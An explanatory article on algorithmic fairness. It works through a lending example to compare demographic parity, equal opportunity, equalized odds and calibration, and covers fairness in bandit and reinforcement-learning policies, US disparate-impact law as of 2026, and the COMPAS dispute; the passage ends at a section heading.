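# Fairness in algorithmic decisions: group criteria for classifiers and fairness constraints on learned policies

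## Classifiers, policies and the vocabulary of fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study of what it means for an automated decision to treat people fairly, and of how to build systems that do so. People used to make most of these decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, a college place or release on bail. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) described a field that had grown within a few years from a small number of papers into a major branch of machine learning, although its most basic question, what fairness should mean, was still open.

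AI filters now reject the vast majority of job applications, and about one in 20 reaches an interview, according to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026). However, Hale (2026) reported in *Over half of firms are still holding off using AI for recruitment* that most firms had not yet used AI for any of this work.

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, called the vocabulary of fairness "wildly inconsistent". For example, "demographic parity", "statistical parity", "group fairness" and "equal acceptance rates" are all names for the same condition, that a system accept the same share of each group. It therefore helps to define some terms before arguing about fairness.

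### From features to a decision

A classifier is a rule that predicts an unknown fact about a person, called the outcome, from known facts, called features. For example, a lender's classifier might use an applicant's income and credit history to predict whether they will repay a loan. In supervised learning, an algorithm builds the rule from past cases that record both the features and the outcome.

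Most classifiers work in two steps. The first turns the features into a single number, the score. Ideally the score is the probability of the outcome given the features, but cruder scores are common. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in their textbook chapter *Classification*, give the example of body mass index, which combines height and weight into one number. The second step compares the score with a threshold, such as a body mass index of 30 to flag a risk of diabetes, and everyone above the threshold gets the same answer.

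The right threshold depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. If a lender gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default, the expected gain from an applicant who repays with probability *p* is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is positive only if *p* is above one half. If a default cost the lender 3, the expected gain would be *p* − 3(1 − *p*), and the threshold would rise to three quarters. Both thresholds follow from the lender's gains and losses alone, without any fairness criterion.

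A confusion matrix sorts people into four cells by decision and outcome. Here the positive decision is to accept a loan applicant, and the positive outcome is repayment. A true positive is an applicant who gets the loan and repays it, and a false positive is one who gets it and defaults. A false negative is an applicant the lender refuses who would have repaid, and a true negative is one the lender refuses who would have defaulted.

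Several rates follow from these counts:

- The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender accepts.
- The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender accepts.
- The positive predictive value is the share of accepted applicants who repay.
- The base rate is the share of a whole group that repays or would repay, whatever the lender decides.

For an applicant who would repay a loan, the true positive rate is the chance of being approved. The positive predictive value matters to the lender because it is the chance that a loan it has made will be repaid. Much of the disagreement over group definitions of fairness is about which of these matters more. Unlike either of them, the base rate describes only the group, so it stays the same when the lender moves the threshold.

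Whom a false positive harms depends on which outcome is called "positive". Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied risk scores for criminal defendants, where the positive outcome is committing another crime. A false positive is then a defendant whom the score marks as high-risk but who never reoffends, so the error harms the defendant. In the lending case, a false positive causes the lender a loss, while a false negative harms the applicant. These terms can switch even within lending, because many analysts predict default instead of repayment. Chouldechova's data also illustrate how much real base rates can differ, with 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffending.

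### A lender and two groups

Suppose the lender has 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. These are protected groups, meaning groups defined by a trait such as race or sex whose treatment someone wants to compare. The score has three levels, and each level means the same thing in both groups. The groups differ only in how many members are at each level.

| Score | Chance of repaying | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Expected profit per loan |
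|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 50 | 20 | +0.8 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 30 | 30 | +0.2 |
| Low | 0.2 | 20 | 50 | −0.6 |

In group A the expected number of repayers is 45 + 18 + 4 = 67. In group B it is 18 + 18 + 10 = 46. The base rates are therefore 67% and 46%.

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 1, the lender accepts everyone with a high or medium score and refuses the rest. The expected results look like this:

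| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (accepted, repay) | 63 | 36 |
| False positives (accepted, default) | 17 | 14 |
| False negatives (refused, would have repaid) | 4 | 10 |
| True negatives (refused, would have defaulted) | 16 | 40 |
| Selection rate (share accepted) | 80% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 94% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 52% | 26% |
| Positive predictive value | 79% | 72% |
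| Profit | 46 | 22 |

Total profit is 68, more than any other single threshold brings in. Lending only to high scorers brings in 56, and lending to everybody brings in 26.

Is this lender treating group B unfairly? Its rule ignores group membership and gives any two applicants with the same score the same answer, yet it accepts 80% of one group and 50% of the other. Among people who would have repaid, it rejects 6% of group A and 22% of group B. Telling the lender to ignore group membership would change nothing, because it already does. Even where a classifier had been using group membership, the instruction would often do little in realistic data, since many mildly informative features can together reveal a person's group. *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, illustrates this with browsing history, where a visit to any one website is weak evidence of a person's sex but a long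 list of sites can reveal it.

The example makes the lender's task easier by assuming that the scores are correct and that the recorded outcome is the one the lender cares about. Chouldechova and Roth point out that the second assumption often fails. Courts want to predict crime, but the data record arrests, and police arrest more people where they patrol more. A base rate computed from such data therefore partly reflects how heavily police patrol an area.

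### Policies and repeated choice

A classifier makes a prediction. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. The lender's rule is a simple policy that accepts with probability 1 at high and medium scores and with probability 0 at low ones. The probabilities can also fall between 0 and 1, which matters a lot once a system has to learn. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that looks for good policies by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward for each action.

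Its simplest setting is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. For example, a firm might fill one post a month from one of several applicant pools. It does not know how productive hires from each pool are on average, it sees the productivity only of the people it hires, and this month's choice does not change next month's situation. In the contextual version, the firm also sees some information about each candidate before choosing. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) describes lending this way: in each round, a lender sees one applicant from each of several populations, picks one, and learns how that loan turned out.

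Hiring changes the situations a firm faces later, because today's recruits alter who works there and perhaps who applies next year. A Markov decision process (MDP) models this effect. At each step the system is in some state, and an action yields a reward and affects which state comes next. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) use hiring as their running example in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*. The action is a choice of which applicants to target and hire, the reward is the short-term effect on productivity, and the state includes the make-up of the workforce and of the applicant pool. A bandit problem is an MDP with one state, as Reuel and Ma (2024) explain in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field.

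Once actions have delayed effects, the firm needs a way to weigh later rewards against present ones. The discount factor, γ, does this. It is a number below 1, and a reward *k* steps from now counts γ to the power *k* times as much as the same reward today. The long-term value of an action, Q*(s,a), is the expected discounted reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally ever after. In symbols, with *r* for the immediate reward and s′ for the next state:

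Q*(s,a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′) ]

Suppose that hiring from a familiar pool brings a reward of 1 a year and leaves the firm as it is. Hiring from an unfamiliar pool brings only 0.5 this year, because the firm has to learn how to judge and train these people, but the firm then earns 1.2 every year. With γ = 0.9, the unfamiliar pool has a long-term value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.3, where 12 is the discounted value of earning 1.2 a year forever. The familiar pool has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 11.3 = 11.17. The gap is small because Q* is calculated as if the firm makes the better choice next year, so hiring from the familiar pool now only delays the gain. With γ = 0.5, the familiar pool has the higher value, at 2 against 1.7. The two pools have equal value when γ is about 0.71.

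So which pool is "better" depends on how patient the firm is. This does little harm in a planning exercise, but it is awkward when a definition of fairness uses Q* to determine which applicants deserve preference.

### Learning on people

The standard theory of classification treats the population as a fixed table of people with features and outcomes, which the classifier cannot alter. A system that learns by acting instead builds its table as it goes, and its decisions determine which rows it observes.

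The lender in the earlier example must have lent to some low scorers to know that they repay with probability 0.2. If the true figure for group B's low scorers were 0.6, a lender that believed it was 0.2 would refuse them all, observe no repayments, and go on believing 0.2. To find out, it has to explore, which means taking an action that currently looks worse in order to gather information. The alternative, exploitation, is to act on present estimates.

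Suppose the lender explores by accepting low scorers with probability 0.1. If the original estimates are right, it makes seven extra loans on average, two in group A and five in group B, and its profit falls from 68 to 63.8. It can also expect 5.6 extra defaults, four of them in group B. Chouldechova and Roth raise this concern, that the harm exploration does to individuals may fall mainly on one part of the population. They also worry that if it seems wrong to take an action that looks bad for the person affected, as it may in medicine, learning slows down, and the delay might itself produce unfairness.

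But exploration can also benefit the people it selects. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) used job applications to a Fortune 500 firm to compare its human recruiters with two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. A supervised-learning model selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. A bandit algorithm ranked applicants by the top of the plausible range for that chance, so between two applicants with the same prediction, it selected the one whose estimate was less certain. Both algorithms updated on the outcomes of their choices, but only the bandit algorithm considered how much it could learn from an interview when choosing whom to select.

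| | Human recruiters | Supervised learning | Bandit algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of those selected whom the firm would hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The second row is partly an estimate. The firm never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms picked, so Li and colleagues inferred their prospects from similar people it did interview. This works only if the recruiters were not acting on signs of quality missing from the data. That assumption seems reasonable, since the recruiters saw largely the same résumés as the algorithms and did not meet the applicants. Also, applicants passed by strict screeners did no better than those passed by lenient ones. A bigger reservation is that "quality" here mostly means the firm's later decision to hire, although performance ratings for a small subset support the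 same conclusion.

An unpromising interview takes up an applicant's afternoon, but an unpromising loan can do a borrower much more harm, so the result does not directly apply to lending. Even in hiring, the bandit algorithm treats two equally promising people differently because the firm has seen fewer applicants like one of them. Nobody working with a fixed dataset has to decide whether that is acceptable. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues regard such questions as urgent wherever systems experiment on their users autonomously, in areas such as transport and healthcare. Jabbari and colleagues require fairness at every step of learning because they think the people on whom the system trains could be badly mistreated if early decisions were exempt, especially if the training is long or never stops.

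Definitions of fairness for all these systems fall into two families. A group criterion requires some statistic, such as the selection rate (demographic parity) or the true positive rate (equal opportunity), to be equal across protected groups. A merit rule constrains each choice, allowing a system to choose one option with higher probability than another only if the first option's expected reward, immediate or long-term, is higher.

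## Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds

The simplest proposal for a fair classifier is to delete the protected attribute, such as race or sex, and predict from the remaining features. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject it because other features, which they call redundant encodings, can reveal the deleted attribute.

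A single feature, such as the language a family speaks at home, may reveal someone's group, and so can many weak features combined, such as those in a browsing history. Suppose a dataset holds 100 unrelated yes-or-no features, each true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Guessing someone's group from one feature is right 60% of the time, but guessing whichever group more of the 100 features point to is right about 98% of the time. An algorithm that minimises prediction error will use such a combination whenever group membership helps to predict repayment, even though nobody designed it to.

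Proxies are only part of the problem. The lender in the running example already ignores group membership, yet its selection rates still differ between groups. If it kept no record of group membership, it could not detect this difference.

### Three definitions

Let D = 1 if the lender accepts an applicant, let Y = 1 if the applicant repays or would repay, and let G be the applicant's group. Then Pr(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the lender accepts a member of group A.

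- **Demographic parity:** Pr(D = 1 | G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B). The lender accepts the same share of each group.
- **Equal opportunity:** Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B). Among people who would repay, the lender accepts the same share of each group, so the true positive rates are equal.
- **Equalized odds:** equal opportunity holds, and so does the matching condition for people who would default, Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B). Both the true positive rates and the false positive rates are equal.

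The lender fails all three criteria. Its selection rates for the two groups are 80% and 50%, its true positive rates are 94% and 78%, and its false positive rates are 52% and 26%.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as replacements for demographic parity. Equalized odds lets the decision depend on group membership only through the outcome. If more people in group A would repay, the lender may accept more of them, but it may not treat a repayer from A differently from a repayer from B. Equal opportunity is weaker and protects only those who would repay. A score satisfies equalized odds if repayers have the same distribution of scores in every group, and defaulters do too. Any single threshold on such a score then also satisfies equalized odds.

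Demographic parity does not depend on Y, so anyone with a list of applicants and decisions can check it. Equal opportunity and equalized odds require knowing who would have repaid, which a lender never observes for the people it refuses. The lender has to estimate their outcomes or find a source that recorded them independently of its own decisions.

### The case for comparing selection rates

One argument for demographic parity is that selection rates do not depend on the recorded outcome, which may be biased. When arrests stand in for crimes, for example, equalizing error rates against the arrest record preserves any bias in it. A second argument is that a gap in selection rates often exposes a requirement that excludes people for no good reason.

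*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971, is the classic example. The company required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, still prohibited the requirements, under what lawyers call disparate-impact liability.

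Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, thinks the same reasoning suits AI. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. She worries that automated screeners reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. Comparing selection rates is useful here because it works even when nobody can inspect the system.

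### The four-fifths rule

The EEOC and three other federal agencies set a numerical threshold for adverse impact in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. The rule covers hiring and promotion, not loans, but an employer with the lender's rates would fall well below the threshold, since 50% is 0.625 of 80%.

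The guidelines leave room for judgement. An employer that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.67, but hiring one more woman would close the gap, and the agencies may disregard differences based on such small numbers. They may also disregard a gap caused by a special recruiting drive that attracted an unusual pool of applicants. A ratio above four-fifths can still count against an employer if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

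An employer that fails the rule can still keep its procedure if it validates it, which means showing in a formal study that the procedure predicts or represents performance on the job. Under the guidelines, an employer choosing between two procedures that are about equally valid should use the one with less adverse impact. The rule is therefore quite different from a demographic parity constraint on a classifier, which forbids the gap whatever the explanation for it.

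Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

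### Its legal standing in late 2026

The US government has turned against this approach. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Its main objection is that holding employers liable for unequal results, whatever their likely intent, pushes them to decide by race. It cites New Haven, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better. In the Office's view, a disparity matters only as evidence of intentional discrimination. It also says that employers need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and that aptitude tests count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.

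The lending example gives the complaint some force. If a regulator required the four-fifths ratio, the lender's most profitable way to comply would be to refuse medium scorers in group A until A's selection rate fell to 62.5%. Its profit would drop from 68 to 64.5, and group B would get no additional loans. A defender of the guidelines would answer that they do not require this, since a lender whose score predicts repayment could validate it and keep the 80–50 split. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that validation is so onerous, with between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation depending on the type of study, that employers balance the numbers instead. Much therefore depends on how burdensome validation is. It should be manageable for a lender that already tracks who repays, and harder for a firm that screens résumés and never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

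The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It leaves private lawsuits and state law in place, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. But two weeks after the opinion, the White House office that reviews regulations had renewed the guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026).

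A similar change for lenders took effect on July 21, 2026, when the federal rule implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act dropped its mention of disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the reading of the Act behind this change.

The Supreme Court may soon say more about what a comparison of selection rates can prove. In October it agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Parents argue that an admissions policy that never mentions race was designed to reduce the number of Asian American students. Asian American students' share fell after the policy changed, but the lower courts dismissed the case because these students were still not underrepresented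 relative to the applicant pool. By that test, a neutral-looking rule that cut group A's acceptance rate from 80% to 50% would do group A no legally relevant harm, since the lender would still accept A as often as B. The justices will decide whether people who say a neutral policy targets them must show disproportionate harm.

### Two objections to demographic parity

Dwork and colleagues criticised demographic parity in *Fairness through Awareness* (2012) and preferred a rule of treating similar individuals similarly. Hardt and colleagues restate two of their objections.

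The first is that demographic parity permits careless selection in one group. Suppose the lender accepts the 50 high scorers from group A and picks 50 members of group B by lottery. This satisfies parity because the selection rates are equal. But only 23 of the 50 borrowers from B can be expected to repay, ten of B's 20 high scorers go without a loan, and the lender loses 4 on group B where careful selection would have earned it 22. This can happen without ill will, and Hardt and colleagues note that the lender may simply have too little data on one group to tell its good applicants from its bad ones. Equal opportunity would rule this selection out, since the lender accepts 67% of A's repayers and only half of B's.

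The second objection is that demographic parity rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. If the lender could foresee every outcome, it would accept exactly the 67 repayers in A and the 46 in B, for a profit of 113. Under parity, it could instead accept 46 from each group and refuse 21 people in A who it knows would repay, or accept 67 from each and lend to 21 people in B who it knows will default. Either way, its profit falls to 92.

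Hardt and colleagues say that the perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory, because it represents what actually happens. That is convincing for loans, where the lender cares about repayment and can measure it, but much less so where the recorded outcome is a poor proxy. A perfect predictor of arrests, for example, would reproduce any bias in policing. Someone might also argue that base rates differ because of past injustice, and that a lender should not pass this on even if it predicts repayment correctly. The second objection to parity does not answer that person, because it shows only that parity reduces accuracy, which they may accept. The first objection should still concern them, because a lottery among B's applicants does nothing to repair an injustice.

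### Adjusting a score after training

Hardt and colleagues also gave a post-processing method, which can satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds without retraining. It takes a finished score and works out new decision rules from the score, group and outcome of each person in a dataset.

The first step is to calculate, separately for each group, the false positive rate and the true positive rate at every possible threshold. Plotted with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, these points form the group's ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic"). With three score levels, the lender has only four points per group:

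| The lender accepts | A: false positive rate | A: true positive rate | B: false positive rate | B: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| High scores | 15% | 67% | 4% | 39% |
| High and medium scores | 52% | 94% | 26% | 78% |
| Everybody | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Equal opportunity requires the two groups to be at the same height on this graph, which means they have the same true positive rate. For each rate it tries, the method finds the threshold that achieves it in each group and calculates the profit. The search for the best rate is quick because profit has a single peak as the rate varies. A computer can try two rates, discard the part of the range beyond the less profitable one, and repeat.

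The best true positive rate for the lender is 78%, which group B already has. A higher rate would require accepting low scorers in B, of whom four default for every one who repays, while a lower rate would mean turning away profitable medium scorers in both groups. So group B's rule stays the same, and the lender has to lower group A's true positive rate from 94% to 78%. If the score were finely graded, the lender could do this by setting a somewhat stricter threshold for A. Because the score has only three levels, the lender instead accepts all of A's high scorers and about 41% of its medium scorers, chosen by lottery.

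Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both rates must be equal, so the two groups have to be at the same point. Using a separate threshold for each group achieves this only where their curves cross, and they may not cross anywhere useful. The lender can solve this problem by choosing randomly between thresholds. For example, if it accepts all high scorers and flips a coin for each medium scorer, it lands halfway along the straight line between two points on the curve. By mixing thresholds in this way, it can reach any point in the area between a group's curve and the diagonal from 0% to 100%, where decisions are no better than random. This area is called the convex hull of the curve.

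A pair of rates is possible for both groups only if it lies in both areas. At each false positive rate, the upper edge of the overlap is the lower of the two groups' curves, so the group for which the score works worse at that point sets the limit. The final step is to find the most profitable point on this edge and give each group the mixture of thresholds that reaches it. The lender's most profitable point has a false positive rate of 23% and a true positive rate of 73%. To reach it, the lender accepts the high scorers in both groups, along with 21% of the medium scorers in group A and 86% of those in group B.

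The lender loses nothing by keeping the original score and adjusting only the decisions, provided the score is the true probability of repayment given everything known about the applicant, including their group. Any fair rule that uses all the features can be turned into one that uses only group and score by replacing each applicant's features with those of a random person who has the same group and score before applying the rule. Since the score already contains everything the features reveal about repayment, the error rates stay the same on average. Some fair rule that uses only group and score is therefore as good as the best fair rule that uses all the features.

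Hardt and colleagues bound the loss added by using an imperfect score instead of the ideal one. The bound depends on *d*, the largest difference between the two scores in the share of people above a threshold, across all thresholds, groups and outcomes. If the loss from each mistake is at most 1, the adjusted rule's average loss per person exceeds that of the best fair rule by at most 2√2·*d*. A difference of 0.01 therefore adds at most about 0.028. The bound compares the adjusted rule only with other fair rules, so it doesn't guarantee that the rule performs well. Hardt and colleagues recommend collecting better data first and adjusting the decisions only when that is no longer an option.

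### What the lender and its applicants lose

In the example, the lender can satisfy demographic parity just as simply by refusing all of group A's medium scorers, which leaves 50 acceptances in each group. The lottery results below are averages, so some are fractions.

| | Loans to A | Loans to B | True positive rates (A, B) | False positive rates (A, B) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80 | 50 | 94%, 78% | 52%, 26% | 68 |
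| Equal opportunity | 62.4 | 50 | 78%, 78% | 30%, 26% | 64.5 |
| Equalized odds | 56.4 | 45.9 | 73%, 73% | 23%, 23% | 62.4 |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 67%, 78% | 15%, 26% | 62 |

Group B receives no additional loans under any of the three constraints, and it receives four fewer under equalized odds. The lender reaches equality by treating group A worse because refusing one of A's medium scorers costs it 0.2, while accepting one of B's low scorers costs 0.6. It could instead satisfy parity by raising B's selection rate to 80%, but its profit would fall to 50, and 24 of the 30 additional borrowers would probably default.

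This result follows from the numbers, not from the definitions. If low scorers repaid with probability 0.45 instead of 0.2, each loan to one of them would lose only 0.1 on average. The most profitable way to achieve parity would then be to make 30 more loans to group B, for a total profit of 65. A group criterion alone therefore does not guarantee B more loans, and somebody who supports one for that reason needs to know how likely the marginal applicants are to repay.

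Hardt and colleagues argue that their definitions make the company bear the losses from poor prediction, and that it can reduce those losses, for example by collecting better data on groups whose outcomes it predicts badly. The lender does have an incentive to improve its score, since equal opportunity costs it 3.5 with the present score and would cost it nothing with a perfect one.

Until the score improves, however, equal opportunity hurts some applicants as well as the company. It leaves about 18 medium scorers in group A without loans, and about 11 of them would have repaid.

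The method also poses a legal problem because it applies a different cutoff to each group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to do this by race or sex on employment tests. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral-looking measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer in the United States might therefore be able to use the calculation to measure a problem but not to correct it.

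### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues applied the definitions to a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003. The scores ran from 300 to 850, and the groups were Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within the following 18 to 24 months. Because the credit bureau saw all of a person's known accounts, this outcome did not depend on one lender's decision to accept them.

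The study imagined a lender that breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which corresponds to a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans. For such a lender, a bad loan costs about 4.6 times as much as a good loan brings in. The benchmark was a lender free to set a different threshold for each race purely to maximise profit. The other rules earned the following shares of that maximum:

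| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everybody (race-blind) | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Ignoring race barely reduced the lender's profit, and it helped Black applicants little. Under both the race-blind and the profit-maximising thresholds, Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than comparable applicants from other groups. Under demographic parity, they found it easier. The same reversal occurs in the lending example, where demographic parity gives A's repayers a lower chance of a loan than B's.

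Equalized odds was expensive because the score predicted default more accurately for white people than for the other groups. Equal opportunity let the lender use that extra accuracy to avoid white defaulters, but equalized odds made it classify everybody as poorly as the group it could predict least well. The lender became more cautious, so people in every group who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan. In the example, group B loses four loans through the same effect on a smaller scale.

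These percentages are now out of date, and even in 2016 they were an illustration more than an estimate. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account as the outcome partly because it happens often enough to show clearly how the definitions differ. At the same cutoff, the chance of default on an individual new loan was only about 2%. The ranking of the definitions can also change with the circumstances. In the lending example, equalized odds keeps only slightly more of the maximum profit than demographic parity (92% versus 91%).

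Better prediction lowers the costs of equal opportunity and equalized odds but raises the cost of demographic parity. In the example, replacing the three-level score with perfect foresight reduces the cost of equal opportunity from 5% of the maximum profit to zero and that of equalized odds from 8% to zero, while the cost of demographic parity rises from 9% to 19%. If a lender's groups have different base rates, the gap between the costs of equal opportunity and demographic parity may well be larger under a model far more accurate than the 2003 scores.

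### Different causes, identical statistics

All three definitions use only the decisions or scores, the outcomes and the groups. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious because the results don't depend on what the features mean or how they arose. They showed that this is a serious limitation by constructing two situations that no oblivious test can distinguish, even though the situations seem to require opposite verdicts.

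Let G be +1 for members of group A and −1 for members of group B, with half the population in each. In both situations, 88% of group A and 12% of group B repay, a deliberately extreme difference.

In the first situation, the lender sees each applicant's financial record, summarized by a number X. X is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is +1 among repayers and −1 among defaulters. Given the outcome, X is independent of group. Group membership also helps to predict repayment, so the most accurate score is X + G, which adds a point for applicants in group A and subtracts one for those in group B. This looks like outright profiling. The score X alone satisfies equalized odds.

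In the second situation, repayment depends only on wealth, W. The chance of repaying is 1/(1 + e^(−2W)) in both groups, but members of group A tend to be richer. The most accurate score is W itself, but it fails equalized odds, even though a lender using it would seem to be considering only people's finances. To satisfy the definition, the lender has to use W − G, which subtracts one point from the score of each member of group A and adds one point to the score of each member of group B.

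The proof that the statistics match has two parts, the first of which concerns the distribution of scores. In the first situation, a repayer in group A has an average score of 1 + 1 = 2, and a defaulter in group A has an average of −1 + 1 = 0. Group A's scores are therefore a blend of two bell curves, with 88% centred on 2 and 12% centred on 0. Group B's blend has 12% centred on 0 and 88% centred on −2. In the second situation, Hardt and colleagues give wealth these same distributions.

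The second part is the chance of repayment at each score. In the first situation, the odds of repaying given the group alone are e^(2G), and seeing the record multiplies them by e^(2X), giving e^(2(X + G)). These odds depend only on the total score, and converting them to a probability gives the formula for wealth. So the two situations have the same groups, the same scores within each group and the same chance of repayment at every score. The corrected scores also match, because in both cases they are the accurate score minus G.

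Two applicants, one from each group, both have an average record, X = 0. In the first situation, the accurate score gives one an 88% chance of repaying and the other a 12% chance, purely because of their groups, and equalized odds removes the difference. In the second situation, the same two rows of data describe one person with wealth of +1 and another with wealth of −1, so the correction makes the lender ignore a real difference in their finances. Many people would welcome the correction in the first case and object to it in the second.

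Access to the features would not settle the matter either, because a dataset could contain all three columns, with W always equal to X + G, and still fit both stories. For this reason, Hardt and colleagues treat a failed test as grounds for investigation but do not treat a passed one as proof of fairness. To find out why group A repays more often, the investigator would need to know how people come by their wealth and their records. The lender's table of scores and repayments does not contain that information.

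## Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The lender's score fails equalized odds, but it is calibrated, which many people also associate with fairness. A medium score means a 60% chance of repaying, whichever group the applicant belongs to. In a 2016 public dispute over a risk score for criminal defendants, one side appealed to equal error rates and the other to calibration. Within months, several groups of researchers had proved that an imperfect score can rarely satisfy both.

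### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Courts in many parts of the United States have used it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), did not include race among the inputs.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them were arrested again within two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk. Here the positive outcome is reoffending, not repayment, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who scored below 5.

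| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated higher-risk. Northpointe responded that the score's positive predictive values were similar for the two groups. According to Chouldechova, other critics of ProPublica's analysis found that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges who use the score,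 but that it looks very different to the defendants wrongly marked as future criminals.

ProPublica's dataset contained too many reoffenders, an error that neither side noticed at first. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traced it to the way ProPublica applied its two-year cutoff. The overall reoffending rate should have been about 36%, not 45%. The mistake inflated the base rates and positive predictive values but barely changed the error rates, because each error rate is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The base rates of 51% and 39% are probably too high, but they still illustrate the conflict.

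### Four more definitions

- **Calibration within groups:** in every group, a share *s* of the people with score *s* have the outcome.
- **Predictive parity:** the positive predictive value is the same in every group.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome receive the same average score in every group.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in every group.

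Calibration lets a decision-maker read a score the same way for everybody. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so they can be calibrated only in the weaker sense that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group. The scores roughly met this standard across race but not across sex. ProPublica found that 47.5% of high-risk women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of high-risk men. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for both would overestimate the danger from women.

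Predictive parity is similar to calibration but can fail even when calibration holds. The lender's score is perfectly calibrated, yet 79% of the borrowers it accepts from group A repay, compared with 72% from group B, because a larger share of A's accepted applicants are high scorers. If the lender accepted only high scorers, the repayment rate would be 90% in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend equalized odds from yes-or-no decisions to scores. The lender's score fails both because repayers' scores average 0.78 in group A and 0.63 in group B, and defaulters' scores average 0.45 in group A and 0.31 in group B.

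### Chouldechova's identity

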